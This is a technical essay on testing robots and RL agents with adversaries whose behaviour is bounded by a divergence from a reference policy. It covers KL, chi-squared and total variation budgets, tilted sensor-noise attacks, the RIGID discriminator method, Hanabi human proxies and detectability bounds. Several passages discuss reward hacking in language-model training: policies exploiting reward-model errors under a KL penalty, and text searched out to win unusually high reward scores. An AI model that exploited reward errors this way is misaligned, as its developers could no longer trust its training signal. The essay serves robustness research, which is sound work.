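Cohen and colleagues recommend KL over simpler distances because it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are very unlikely under the reference, but this is true only up to a point. With a KL budget of 0.1, an adversary can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to 3.7% and that of a one-in-a-million event to 1.2%, so an event that was a thousand times rarer becomes only about three times rarer. A chi-squared budget of 0.1 limits the same two events to 1.1% and 0.03%, and a total variation budget of 0.1 allows about 10% for both.

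KL is lenient towards rare events because the divergence from forcing one grows only logarithmically with its rarity. Making an event of reference probability p happen every time gives a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats, as *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* points out for an adversary that always picks the worst next state. In the four-behaviour example, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, while the chi-squared divergence, 1/p − 1, is 999.

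The leniency becomes serious when rare failures can be arbitrarily bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that when agents maximise a flawed reward under a KL penalty, some policies with very little divergence can score very highly on errors in the reward if large errors are common enough. The same arithmetic applies to an adversary. Suppose a failure that costs the victim L points has a reference probability of 1/L³, and the adversary raises this to 1/√L. If L is a million, the average loss is 1,000 points and the divergence is 0.034 nats. If L is a hundred million, the average loss is 10,000 points and the divergence is only 0.0045 nats. When failures of every size are available, any KL budget above zero allows unlimited damage. A chi-squared budget limits the damage if the returns have finite variance under the reference.

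Bounded rewards remove the problem, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* also says, and a simulated robot task of fixed length normally has bounded rewards. The danger in such a task is more practical, because a designer who sets an enormous penalty for injury to express how bad it is also gives a KL-bounded adversary a strong reason to use its whole KL budget on causing injury.

### Different people, same damage

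Adversaries that do the same average damage can behave differently. The next table compares three adversaries that each reduce the robot's average return to 8.18. Each one uses a different divergence and deviates from the reference behaviour by the smallest amount, under that divergence, that achieves this return.

| Behaviour and return | Reference | Chi-squared adversary | KL(ν‖ρ) adversary | Total variation adversary |
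|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds still, 10 | 90.0% | 80.1% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Shifts in seat, 6 | 8.0% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Pulls arm away, 0 | 1.9% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Leans into robot, −50 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The chi-squared adversary acts like a generally awkward patient, fidgeting and pulling away more than usual. The total variation adversary behaves normally except that it occasionally causes a collision. The KL adversary falls between them. The chi-squared adversary is more useful for testing how the robot copes with a difficult patient, while the KL adversary is more useful for finding a single dangerous movement.

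Belousov and Peters (2017), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, explain where these shapes come from. They studied an agent that improves its own policy while staying close to its previous one, and replacing the agent's reward with the victim's loss gives the bounded adversary. The KL solution reweights each behaviour exponentially in the return R. As long as no probability becomes negative, the chi-squared solution is linear in R, with ν/ρ = 1 − (R − R̄)/2λ, where R̄ is the average return with the reference person.

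KL and chi-squared belong to a family of divergences with one parameter, α, which is 0 for reverse KL, 1 for KL and 2 for chi-squared. Belousov and Peters tried values from −20 to 20 on simulated choices between options of different value. When α is large and positive, the policy drops the worst options and chooses almost equally among the rest. When α is large and negative, the policy favours the single best option and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. An adversary with a large positive α would therefore only stop doing whatever helps the victim most, while one with a large negative α would concentrate on the most harmful behaviour.

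Nakanishi and colleagues built an attack on sensor readings that follows the second pattern. The attacker supplies the most damaging reading in the permitted range with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks one at random. This is close to a mixture budget, which fixes how often the adversary acts in place of the reference policy.

There is little evidence on how much the choice of divergence matters in a real test. He et al. repeated their search with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two sets of runs and is not an f-divergence. In some scenarios, this search found less damaging people than their main method at similar levels of naturalness, but it also found failures that the main method had missed. They scored both sets of people with the main method's measure of naturalness, which probably favoured that method. They suggest that several measures together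 may work better than one, which seems right because each divergence steers the search towards a different kind of person.

### A budget per step or for the whole run

If the person chooses at every step instead of once per run, a designer can set a budget for each step or one for the whole trajectory. KL divergences add up over the steps, so 0.01 nats at each of 200 steps totals 2 nats.

The two budgets still permit very different behaviour. Suppose that only one of the 200 steps matters, the one when the robot's arm comes close, and that the person then chooses among the four behaviours with the same probabilities and returns as before. An adversary limited to 0.01 nats per step can lower the average return only to 8.95, because it can't use the allowance from the other 199 steps at that one. An adversary limited to 2 nats for the whole run can use them all at that step, where it leans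 in 38% of the time and lowers the average return to −13.6.

The more realistic budget depends on the kind of deviation the test is meant to represent. A tremor affects every step a little, so a step budget suits it. A cramp or a sneeze is a single large departure, which a step budget of 0.01 rules out.

Other divergences accumulate differently. If the steps are independent, 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the whole run equals the product of the per-step terms, each of which is 1 plus that step's divergence. A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each of 200 steps therefore gives 6.3 for the run, and 0.1 at each step gives about 190 million. A chi-squared budget for the whole run severely limits small, persistent differences.

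The bounded measures have the opposite weakness, because they approach their maximum over a long run. If a reference person stretches at 10% of steps and an adversary at 30%, then after 100 steps the total variation between their trajectories is above 0.96 out of a possible 1, and the triangular discrimination is above 1.86 out of 2. The adversary could then behave far more strangely with almost no increase in either measure.

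He et al. define their divergence budget over whole trajectories, but the classifier that estimates the divergence takes only one moment at a time as input. The estimate therefore reflects how often each situation occurs, but not the order in which situations follow one another. They acknowledge that the failures they find mostly involve position rather than timing. This method also lets a brief, violent movement use little of the budget. In a run of 100 steps, a person who does something wholly unlike the reference at one step and behaves normally at the rest has a triangular divergence of only about 0.01.

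A divergence can compare the choices two policies make or the situations they produce. Brekelmans and colleagues analyse both kinds of penalty, one on the policy in each state and one on the overall frequency of states and actions. The second also penalises an adversary for steering the run into unusual states, even if it acts normally once there.

When the reference policy has memory, a long deviation can also have a small divergence. Suppose the reference is a population in which 1% of people have a strong tremor. An adversary that has a tremor in every run then diverges from the reference by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whether the run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. After a few shaky movements, the reference gives more of them a high probability, so continuing to shake adds almost no divergence.

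Cohen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a reference that is an ideal predictor, which considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives more weight to simple ones. The predictor always gives some probability to the hypothesis that people will start behaving differently after an unprecedented event. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then follow nearly any simple plan from then on, with a total divergence that does not depend on how long it continues. They also trained a language model with total KL divergence limited to 10 or 20 nats. Under the same limit, the model departed further from its ordinary behaviour in longer episodes, since an early departure could permanently change the reference model's predictions.

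Finally, the divergence of a trajectory depends on the victim. The victim's own probabilities cancel out, but its actions affect which states occur, and therefore which of the adversary's choices count. The same simulated person can be within the budget when working with one robot and over it with another. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by taking the largest divergence over every possible sequence of observations, so their limit holds whatever the victim does. For a test of one robot, that limit is stricter than necessary because it counts strange behaviour in situations the robot would never bring about.

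## Finding the worst bounded adversary

A short calculation finds the worst bounded adversary when the other agent chooses once between two actions. A person moving beside a robot makes a hundred choices in a row, and each one affects what later choices can achieve. This longer problem still has an exact solution with a KL penalty and a reference policy whose probabilities are known. If only recordings of the reference exist, researchers have to estimate the divergence while they train the adversary, and both steps can go wrong.

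### One decision

Let Q(b) be the victim's expected return when the adversary takes action b. With a KL penalty, the adversary minimises

Σ_b ν(b) Q(b) + λ Σ_b ν(b) ln(ν(b)/ρ(b))

over all distributions ν. In their 2024 paper on false sensor readings, Nakanishi and colleagues solve a problem of this form with a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to ν(b) to zero gives

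Q(b) + λ ln(ν(b)/ρ(b)) + c = 0

where c is the same for every action. Solving for ν(b) and rescaling gives

ν*(b) = ρ(b) exp(−Q(b)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_b ρ(b) exp(−Q(b)/λ)

Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. Substituting ν* back into the objective gives its lowest possible value, −λ ln Z.

For any other adversary ν, the objective equals −λ ln Z + λ KL(ν‖ν*), so ν falls short of the best adversary, ν*, by exactly λ times its KL divergence from ν*.

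In the earlier example, the person stretches 10% of the time, and the robot's return is 25 if they hold still and 5 if they stretch. With λ = 10, tilting raises the probability of stretching to 45%. The robot's expected return falls from 23 to 16.0, the divergence is 0.41 nats, and the penalised total is 20.1. An adversary that copied the reference would have a total of 23, which is 2.9 higher and therefore worse for an adversary trying to minimise it.

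### Working backwards through a run

When there are many decisions, Q has to include the consequences of each action for the rest of the run. Let V(s) be the lowest penalised total that the adversary can reach from state s onwards, with V = 0 once the run is over. Then

Q(s, b) = Σ_a π(a|s) [r(s, a, b) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a, b) V(s′)]

V(s) = −λ ln Σ_b ρ(b|s) exp(−Q(s, b)/λ)

where r(s, a, b) is the victim's reward for that step. We first calculate V for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. In each state, the best adversary chooses b with probability proportional to ρ(b|s) exp(−Q(s, b)/λ).

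Suppose a run has two steps and λ is 2. At the first step, the reference person leans forward 20% of the time and otherwise sits back. Neither posture affects the reward by itself. At the second step, they stretch 10% of the time. The robot's return is 10 if they don't stretch. A stretch lowers it to 8 if they are sitting back and to 0 if they are leaning forward, because their arm then hits the robot.

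The calculation starts from the second step, where an adversary who is leaning forward should stretch 94% of the time, which gives V = 4.49. One who is sitting back should stretch 23% of the time, which gives V = 9.68. These values are the Q values for the first step, where tilting raises the probability of leaning forward from 20% to 77%. The robot's average return falls from 9.64 to 2.63, at a divergence of 2.28 nats. Leaning forward does no harm by itself, and the adversary does it only to make a later stretch harmful.

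When λ is very large, V is close to the average return with the reference person. As λ approaches zero, V approaches the return under the worst actions that person ever takes.

The averages over the victim's actions and the environment's transitions are inside the exponential because the adversary cannot influence either of them directly. Reweighting whole recorded runs of the reference person by exp(−R/λ), where R is the run's return, would be a mistake because it would also make bad luck, such as a slipping motor, more common and attribute it to the person.

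When a task has no fixed end, the recursion has no last step to start from. Researchers then discount future rewards by a factor γ < 1 and apply the recursion repeatedly to an initial guess. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this converges for their version of the problem. Raising every Q by some amount raises V by the same amount, and raising a single Q never lowers V. Therefore, if two guesses differ by at most d, the values after one more step differ by at most γd.

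### Tilted sensor noise

An exact calculation requires listing every state, which is impossible when the state consists of joint angles. Nakanishi and colleagues instead approximate the tilted distribution by sampling, and use the sensor's ordinary noise as the reference.

At each time step, the attacker draws 64 false readings from the noise distribution. For each one, it finds the action the victim would take after seeing that reading and uses a value network to estimate Q, the return of that action in the true state. It then picks one of the readings with probability proportional to exp(−Q/λ). The noise distribution does not appear in these weights because the candidates already come from it.

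This method needs no gradients and works with noise of any shape, but Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge that it is inaccurate when the best attack is far from ordinary noise. Choosing among 64 candidates can make a reading at most 64 times as likely as it is under ordinary noise. A reading that noise produces once in 10,000 steps therefore appears in at most 0.64% of steps, even when λ is close to zero. Nakanishi and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for anticipating cyber-attacks on large inputs such as images, but useful to engineers who expect noise of a known kind.

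The attacker is also short-sighted. Its value network normally estimates returns as if the attack will stop after the current step, since a real attacker may not know whether the victim's training accounted for attacks. In the two-step example, an adversary that assumed ordinary behaviour at the second step would lean forward 27% of the time instead of 77%. Even if it then stretched as the best adversary does, the robot's average return would be 7.10, compared with 2.63 against an adversary that planned ahead.

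Nakanishi and colleagues also trained more robust victims by adding the recursion to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a network that estimates the value of each action. During training, the network's target for the next state is −λ ln of the average of exp(−V/λ) over 64 noisy readings, with λ = 4 by the end. The table shows the results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The comparison agent uses an existing defence that keeps the victim's actions similar when its observations change slightly. Each score is the median over 16 training runs.

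| Attack on HalfCheetah | Ordinary SAC | Trained for similar actions | Trained with the soft recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,111 | 7,769 | 7,721 |
| Random noise | 3,076 | 6,811 | 7,269 |
| Tilted noise, λ = 24 | 1,747 | 6,369 | 7,212 |
| Tilted noise, λ = 4 | 423 | 3,321 | 6,026 |
| Tilted noise, λ = 1 | 38 | 2,096 | 3,444 |
| Worst of 64 readings | −8 | 1,804 | 2,660 |

Without an attack, the ordinary agent does much better in this task than the agent trained with the recursion. In three other tasks, training with the recursion did not reduce performance without an attack. It helps mainly against attacks no stronger than those the agent trained for. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the agent trained with the recursion scored 3,160 at λ = 4, against 2,626 for the comparison agent. When the attacker always chose the worst of the 64 readings, the agent trained with the recursion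 scored only 568, against 1,416 for the comparison agent.

These comparisons use the same λ rather than the same divergence, which probably puts the ordinary agent at a disadvantage. But the ordinary agent also does much worse under random noise, which doesn't involve λ.

In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues replaced the 64 samples with a neural network trained to match the tilted distribution. Because the attacker gains whatever the victim loses, they could calculate its value function by reversing the sign of the victim's, without training the attacker separately by trial and error. They tested each agent against several attacks and recorded its worst score. In HalfCheetah, the new agent's worst score was 3,584, against 2,026 for an agent trained to keep its actions similar and −51 for ordinary SAC. In Ant, a task with a much larger observation, the scores were 2,757, 68 and −1,953. The agent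 trained to keep its actions similar did slightly better in Walker2d, with 5,180 against the new agent's 4,981.

This shortcut does not carry over directly to a person who moves beside a robot. A false sensor reading hurts the victim only by changing its action, so the victim's value network can predict the damage. A person can also lower the robot's return by moving the itch out of reach, even if the robot's action stays the same. The adversary therefore needs to learn the value of the person's actions, which usually requires many simulated episodes.

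### RIGID: learning from recordings

If the reference policy's probabilities are available, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train a KL-bounded adversary. At each step, the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward, minus a penalty of λ ln(ν(b|s)/ρ(b|s)) for the action it took. Recordings of people do not include the probabilities ρ(b|s). He et al. designed the RIGID algorithm for this situation. It trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the adversary's behaviour from the recordings, and uses its output as the penalty.

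RIGID produces a natural-adversarial frontier, the curve of the best available trade-offs between behaving like the reference and lowering the victim's reward. For the assistive robot, it works as follows:

1. The researchers record the reference person and the robot together for 40 runs of 100 steps, about ten minutes of interaction in total.
2. They choose values of λ between 0.00001 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
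3. For each λ, they train a simulated person to maximise the negative of the robot's reward minus the penalty. The training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy changes at each update, and it alternates one policy update with one update of the discriminator.
4. They score each trained person on two scales. Naturalness is the share of the person's behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the reference. The other score is the robot's negative reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
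5. They find the two values of λ between which naturalness changes the most, and repeat steps 2 to 4 within that interval.
6. They plot all the trained people and connect the outermost points.

Naturalness rises unevenly with λ because training is noisy, so an apparent jump between neighbouring points could be noise. RIGID therefore takes the lowest naturalness among several points on one side and the highest among several on the other, then looks for the largest gap between them. The search had three rounds, each with six values of λ for each of three random seeds, for a total of 54 adversaries per frontier. Each adversary took 12 processor-core hours.

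The discriminator can easily become so good that it gives the adversary no useful guidance. To slow its learning, He and colleagues added noise to its inputs, scaled to how much each joint normally moves, and gradually reduced the noise. They also penalised sharp changes in its output and gave errors on the recordings four times the weight of errors on the adversary's behaviour. For a new task, they recommend first checking that λ = 0 produces a purely harmful person and that a very large λ produces a natural one.

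### What the discriminator measures

The discriminator D gives each observation x a score. In its standard form, which comes from *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), the training loss is

E_ν[(D(x) − 1)²] + E_ρ[(D(x) + 1)²]

with a target of 1 for the adversary's observations and −1 for the reference's. The formula that He and colleagues print has an extra exponential around one of the two terms. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the exponential is in the reference term in the main text and in the adversary's term in the appendix, and the discriminator they derive is the one for the loss without it.

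Minimising the standard loss separately for each x gives

D(x) = (ν(x) − ρ(x))/(ν(x) + ρ(x))

The score is 1 for an observation that only the adversary produces, −1 for one that only the reference produces, and 0 for one that both produce equally often. With this D, the loss equals 2 − Σ (ν − ρ)²/(ν + ρ). The sum is the triangular discrimination, whose maximum is 2.

Subtracting the discriminator's loss from 2 gives an estimate of the divergence. An imperfect discriminator has a higher loss, so it underestimates the divergence and makes the adversary look more natural than it is. A penalty of λ times the triangular discrimination can't exceed 2λ, so if the adversary can lower the robot's return by more than that, it does better by abandoning the reference completely than by copying it.

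The appendix obtains the triangular discrimination by averaging D² over both the reference's and the adversary's observations. In the main text, He and colleagues penalise only the average over the adversary's observations, E_ν[D²], which is not an f-divergence. D² is 1 both for an observation that only the adversary produces and for one that only the reference produces. Once the discriminator has separated the two perfectly, the penalty is therefore the same whether the adversary returns to ordinary movement or stays away from it. To reduce the triangular discrimination, the penalty for each observation should be 2D − D², which rises steadily from −3 for purely reference-like observations to 1 for purely adversarial ones.

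The fourfold weight on the recordings also shifts the scores. The best discriminator becomes (ν − 4ρ)/(ν + 4ρ), which is zero when the adversary produces an observation four times as often as the reference does. A perfect copy of the reference scores −0.6 everywhere, so its average D² is 0.36. An adversary that kept to a quarter of the reference's behaviour, and did all of it four times as often, would incur no penalty. In practice, naturalness tended to rise with λ, so the noise and the other adjustments may prevent this, or the code may differ from the printed formula.

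The weight also affects the plotted naturalness, because RIGID counts an observation as natural when its score is below zero. With an ideal discriminator, someone who stretches 39% of the time instead of 10% would be rated 100% natural. At 41%, every stretch would count as unnatural, and their naturalness would drop to 59%. A real discriminator is smoother, but naturalness can still be high when the frequency of a behaviour has changed a lot.

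Because the discriminator classifies each observation separately, it can also miss a change in timing. Suppose one reference person in ten stretches for the whole run and the others never do. An adversary who stretches during a random tenth of every run shows the stretched position just as often. A discriminator given only positions could not distinguish the two, even though the adversary keeps changing position while the robot works. Velocities, which He and colleagues include among the important features, would show the extra movements but not their order.

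By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between single observations cannot exceed the divergence between whole runs. Leaving the person's actions out of the discriminator's input probably matters less, because an action usually has to change some observation before it can hurt the robot. He and colleagues tried including actions and saw little change.

### Points that no penalty weight reaches

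A sweep over λ can miss part of the frontier even when every training run succeeds. Suppose that the network can learn only three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Divergence | Robot's return | Penalised total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Awkward | 1 | 7 | 7 + λ |
| Dangerous | 2 | 0 | 2λ |

The awkward behaviour beats the ordinary one only if λ is below 3, and it beats the dangerous one only if λ is above 7. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the sweep switches directly from ordinary to dangerous at λ = 5. But the awkward behaviour is the worst one available to a tester with a budget of 1.

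A penalised search finds only the points where a straight line can touch the curve from below, so it misses any point where the curve bulges above that line. Trying more values of λ near the jump, as RIGID does, reveals steep, continuous changes but cannot reveal the awkward behaviour in this example.

An adversary that could flip a coin before each run would not have this problem. If it behaved ordinarily in half of its runs and dangerously in the other half, it would lower the average return to 5 with a divergence of at most 1, because f-divergences are convex. The awkward behaviour would then no longer be on the frontier. Mixing is also a reason to accept the straight lines that He and colleagues draw between their outermost points, because if one fixed discriminator scores both people, mixing them from run to run produces every point on the line.

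A mixture can still be a poor substitute for the missing point. Half of its runs are harmless and the other half disastrous, while the awkward person causes moderate trouble every time. A robot's designers would want to know about both. One way to find the awkward behaviour is to penalise only the divergence above the budget. With a budget of 1 and a penalty of 20 per unit above it, the totals for the three behaviours are 10, 7 and 20, so the search chooses the awkward one.

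### When a weak search makes a victim look safe

All of this assumes that training finds the best adversary for each λ, which He and colleagues acknowledge it may not. A failed search always makes the victim look more robust than it is. If the adversary gets stuck near ordinary behaviour, the robot keeps a high return, just as it would if it could handle anything within the budget. The area under the frontier, which He and colleagues use as a single measure of a robot's vulnerability, also shrinks.

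A trained attacker can disrupt an agent's sensors far more effectively than random disturbances can. In 2025 tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, an ordinary PPO agent scored 5,917 in HalfCheetah without an attack and 5,674 with random disturbances. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with the same limit on the size of each disturbance, reduced its score to −128.

The algorithm used to train the attacker also matters. In Walker2d, an agent trained with PPO and an added defence scored 4,101 against an attacker trained with PPO but only 293 against the same kind of attacker trained with SAC. In Hopper, by contrast, an ordinary PPO agent scored 2,828 against the SAC-trained attacker and 871 against the PPO-trained one. A tester using only one of the two algorithms would have judged one of these agents fairly safe.

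Even with a single algorithm, an attacker's strength depends heavily on its training settings. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained agents with six different defences and attacked each with 432 configurations of one learned attack. The strongest 5% of configurations against each defence overlapped little with those against the others, so an attacker tuned against one defence is often weak against another. Testing a new defence with attackers tuned against older ones may therefore make it look better than it is.

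Andam and colleagues therefore tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, counting repeats with different random seeds. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Several defences did very badly. One defence's score in HalfCheetah fell from 5,666 without an attack to −89 against its strongest attacker, and another's score in Walker2d fell from 6,129 to 401.

They also argue against summarising such tests by the mean or median score. Of the five agents they compared, the one with the best mean and median scores failed catastrophically under some attacks, while another never did. They recommend using the minimum score or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of attackers. The choice of α can change the ranking. In Walker2d, their defence was better than an older one when α was 2% or less, and worse above that.

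When CVaR is averaged over attackers, α is a fraction of the researcher's list of configurations, so adding a hundred useless attackers to the list raises the score without making the agent safer. The minimum does not have this problem, but it favours attackers that were lucky in the test. Andam and colleagues reduce the role of luck by running 1,000 episodes for each attack. Testing the strongest attacker again on new episodes would reduce it further.

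A configuration that handles the penalty badly may drift far from the reference and do a lot of damage. A simple minimum over all configurations would then select it as the strongest attacker. The minimum should cover only adversaries within the same budget, ideally as measured by a discriminator that was not used to train them.

A thorough search takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,300 processor-hours per task to test their six methods. They also tried random searches of 7 to 56 configurations against one defence. None found a stronger attack than the full grid, but the larger searches came close. Training 56 configurations for each of RIGID's 54 adversaries would take about 36,000 core-hours per robot, compared with 648 for the original search. He and colleagues suggest training one adversary first and then adapting it to each λ. This would take less computation,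 but every adversary would inherit the weaknesses of the first.

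## Does a small divergence make an adversary plausible?

When a bounded adversary makes a robot fail, the tester would like to conclude that a real person could do the same. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. The reference policy behaves like the people the robot will meet.
2. An adversary with a small divergence from the reference is hard to tell apart from it.
3. Behaviour that is hard to tell apart from ordinary behaviour could really happen.

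Only the claim about telling the two apart has a mathematical proof, and even that guarantee fades as an observer watches more episodes.

### How well the reference represents people

He and colleagues' simulated reference person may not move much like a real patient, but researchers with many recordings can build a better reference. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) did so for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on hints. They built these human-like partners to test other AI systems, but an adversary could use them as its reference.

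They started with 147,621 games from an online Hanabi community and trained neural networks to predict each player's next move, a method called behavioural cloning. The clones predicted moves well but often could not finish a game. In three-player games they scored zero about 71% of the time, although no game in the dataset has a score of zero. A clone that makes an odd mistake reaches a position that people rarely reach, so it has little training data for what to do next.

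Dizdarević and colleagues then trained the clones by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. The resulting "human proxies" scored zero in only 0.3% of three-player games. In two-player games they averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points out of 25, close to the human average of 23.1. The penalty was the reverse KL divergence, KL(clone‖proxy), so a proxy incurred little penalty for adding a rare new move.

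They checked the proxies in several ways:

- **Predicting moves.** The two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in games they had not seen. The clones did 3 to 8 percentage points better.
- **Style of play.** When a hint was available, people in two-player games gave one on 47% of turns, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%.
- **Playing with clones.** A three-player team of clones averaged 7.2 points. A clone with two proxies averaged 18.9, which suggests that they share conventions.

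Agents that practised without the KL penalty did badly with the proxies, averaging 6.9 points in one comparison. This result is weaker evidence for the penalty than it seems, because those agents also played badly with each other and had not finished learning.

The clones predicted single moves better, but the proxies played whole games more like people, so a tester has to decide which kind of resemblance matters. The prediction results also give a minimum for how far the proxies are from people. The difference between two models' prediction losses equals the difference between their KL divergences from human play. In two-player games, the proxies' losses were 0.05 and 0.07 nats per move higher than the clones'. Since the clones' divergence cannot be negative, KL(people‖proxy) must be at least 0.05 nats per move, or more than 3 nats over a typical game of 66 moves. A KL budget below 3 nats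 per game would therefore exclude the people the proxies imitate.

More data reduces this problem. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, KL(people‖clone) shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This result helps a tester choose a budget large enough to include real people, but it does not limit the adversary's divergence from them, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

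Total variation distances do add up in this way. If the distance is at most 0.10 between people and the model, and at most 0.16 between the model and the adversary, then it is at most 0.26 between people and the adversary. The adversary would be fairly hard to tell from a real person in one episode, but it could still do something that no person ever does.

The Hanabi players also come from one community and follow one collection of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the data still contain varied styles, because players combine these conventions in many ways. They say the ultimate test would be for the proxies to play with people directly, and they leave that test to future work.

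### Errors in rare behaviour

Checks like these mostly cover common moves, but a bounded adversary may depend on something that the reference does once in a thousand runs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a similar problem in language models. Developers often train a model to score well with an automated judge, under a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. If the judge overrates a few rare outputs, it will look accurate on a sample of ordinary outputs because the sample will seldom contain them, but training can then make them common.

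If a simulated person has 100 equally likely unrealistic movements, which together make up 0.1% of their behaviour, a tester who examines 70,000 ordinary samples would miss about half of them. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead draw samples from a distribution designed to cover the models that training might produce. In their simplified version of the problem, about 1,500 such samples would find all 100 errors with 95% probability if the optimisation is strong enough. In their experiments on drafting clinical notes, correcting the judge with ordinary samples left the problem in place, while using their samples reduced it.

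Robot testers can apply the same idea by checking the movements that trained adversaries use. If a movement is physically impossible, the testers can correct the simulation and repeat the search.

### Telling the adversary from the reference

Suppose an observer watches one episode and has to say whether the reference person or the adversary produced it. The observer can raise a false alarm or miss the adversary. The best rule is to name whichever policy was more likely to produce the episode. For each possible episode, this rule contributes the smaller of the two probabilities to the total error, so

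false alarm rate + miss rate = Σ min(ν, ρ) = 1 − TV(ν, ρ)

where the sum runs over all possible episodes and TV is the total variation distance. A total of 1 means that the observer can do no better than guess.

Two inequalities turn a KL budget into a limit on this observer. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2), which is useless from 2 nats upwards because total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives

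TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

which always stays below 1. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends it as the more useful of the two, although Pinsker's is tighter for small divergences. A simpler version, which appears in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), puts the total error at no less than ½ exp(−KL). The guaranteed error therefore falls by 63% with each additional nat.

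An adversary with a divergence of 0.05 nats per episode is hard to detect in one episode. If the episodes are independent, their divergences add up, and a hundred of them come to 5 nats. The inequalities then no longer guarantee that the adversary is hard to detect, though they do not prove that it is easy to detect.

Suppose the reference person stretches their arm in 10% of episodes and the adversary stretches in 20.7%, a divergence of 0.05 nats. The observer counts the stretches and, after 100 episodes, suspects an adversary if there were 15 or more. The last column assumes that the adversary is present half the time.

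| Episodes watched | Total KL (nats) | Lowest total error under Pinsker | Lowest total error under Bretagnolle–Huber | Actual total error | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 55% |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 83% |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 93% |

An observer who sees one episode can barely do better than chance at telling the adversary from the reference behaviour, but one who sees a hundred is usually right. A small divergence per episode is therefore reassuring if the adversary represents an ordinary person on one bad day. If it represents a patient who behaves this way every day for three months, the tester should use the total divergence over those months.

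The triangular discrimination T, which RIGID estimates, limits the observer in much the same way. The total variation distance (TV) is at most √(T/2), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and at least T/2. With T = 0.1, TV is between 0.05 and 0.22. Because RIGID compares single moments in time, these limits apply only to an observer who sees one snapshot of the person's movement.

All these limits assume an observer who knows both policies exactly. A nurse watching the robot does not know what the adversary has learned to do and would probably do worse. A small divergence therefore guarantees that the nurse will struggle to detect the adversary, but the nurse may still miss an adversary with a large divergence. The results of a small study with human participants by Franzmeyer and colleagues are consistent with the general link between low divergence and being hard to notice.

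### Rare catastrophes at a low price

An adversary can be hard to detect in a single episode and still, over many episodes, do something the reference person almost never would. In the stretching example, the two are nearly indistinguishable in any one episode. Over 100 episodes, however, the adversary has about a 50% chance of stretching in 21 or more, compared with 0.08% for the reference person.

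The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. When returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a failure falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, no KL budget limits the damage. Suppose the adversary wants to lower the average return by 10 points. If a failure lowers the return by 1,000 points and the reference person causes it once in a billion runs, the adversary must cause it in 1% of runs, which takes a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If a failure lowers the return by 10,000 points and the reference person causes it once in a trillion runs, the adversary must cause it in only 0.1% of runs, which takes 0.02 nats.

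The worse failure requires less divergence because the divergence is roughly the adversary's failure rate times the logarithm of the ratio between that rate and the reference policy's. Making the failure ten times as harmful cuts the rate needed for the same expected harm to a tenth, while making it a thousand times rarer under the reference policy adds only about 7 to the logarithm. For the two failures to require the same divergence, the worse one would have to occur about once in 10⁶⁹ runs of the reference policy. The required divergence falls towards zero whenever the harm grows faster than the logarithm of the failure's improbability under that policy.

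*Catastrophic Goodhart* also describes a case in which a small gain required a very large divergence. An automated search looked for text that would receive an unusually high score from a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers in training. A language model that used the best text from this search in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, while diverging from its reference behaviour by 13 nats. Even occasional use caused a large divergence because the text was so improbable. The reward models in these tests seemed to have light tails, and KL penalties work much better under those conditions.

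Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1:

D_α(ν‖ρ) = ln E_ρ[(ν/ρ)^α] / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL, and for α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). In the example above, the order-2 divergence is 11.5 nats for the 1,000-point failure and 13.8 nats for the 10,000-point failure, so the worse failure now requires the larger divergence.

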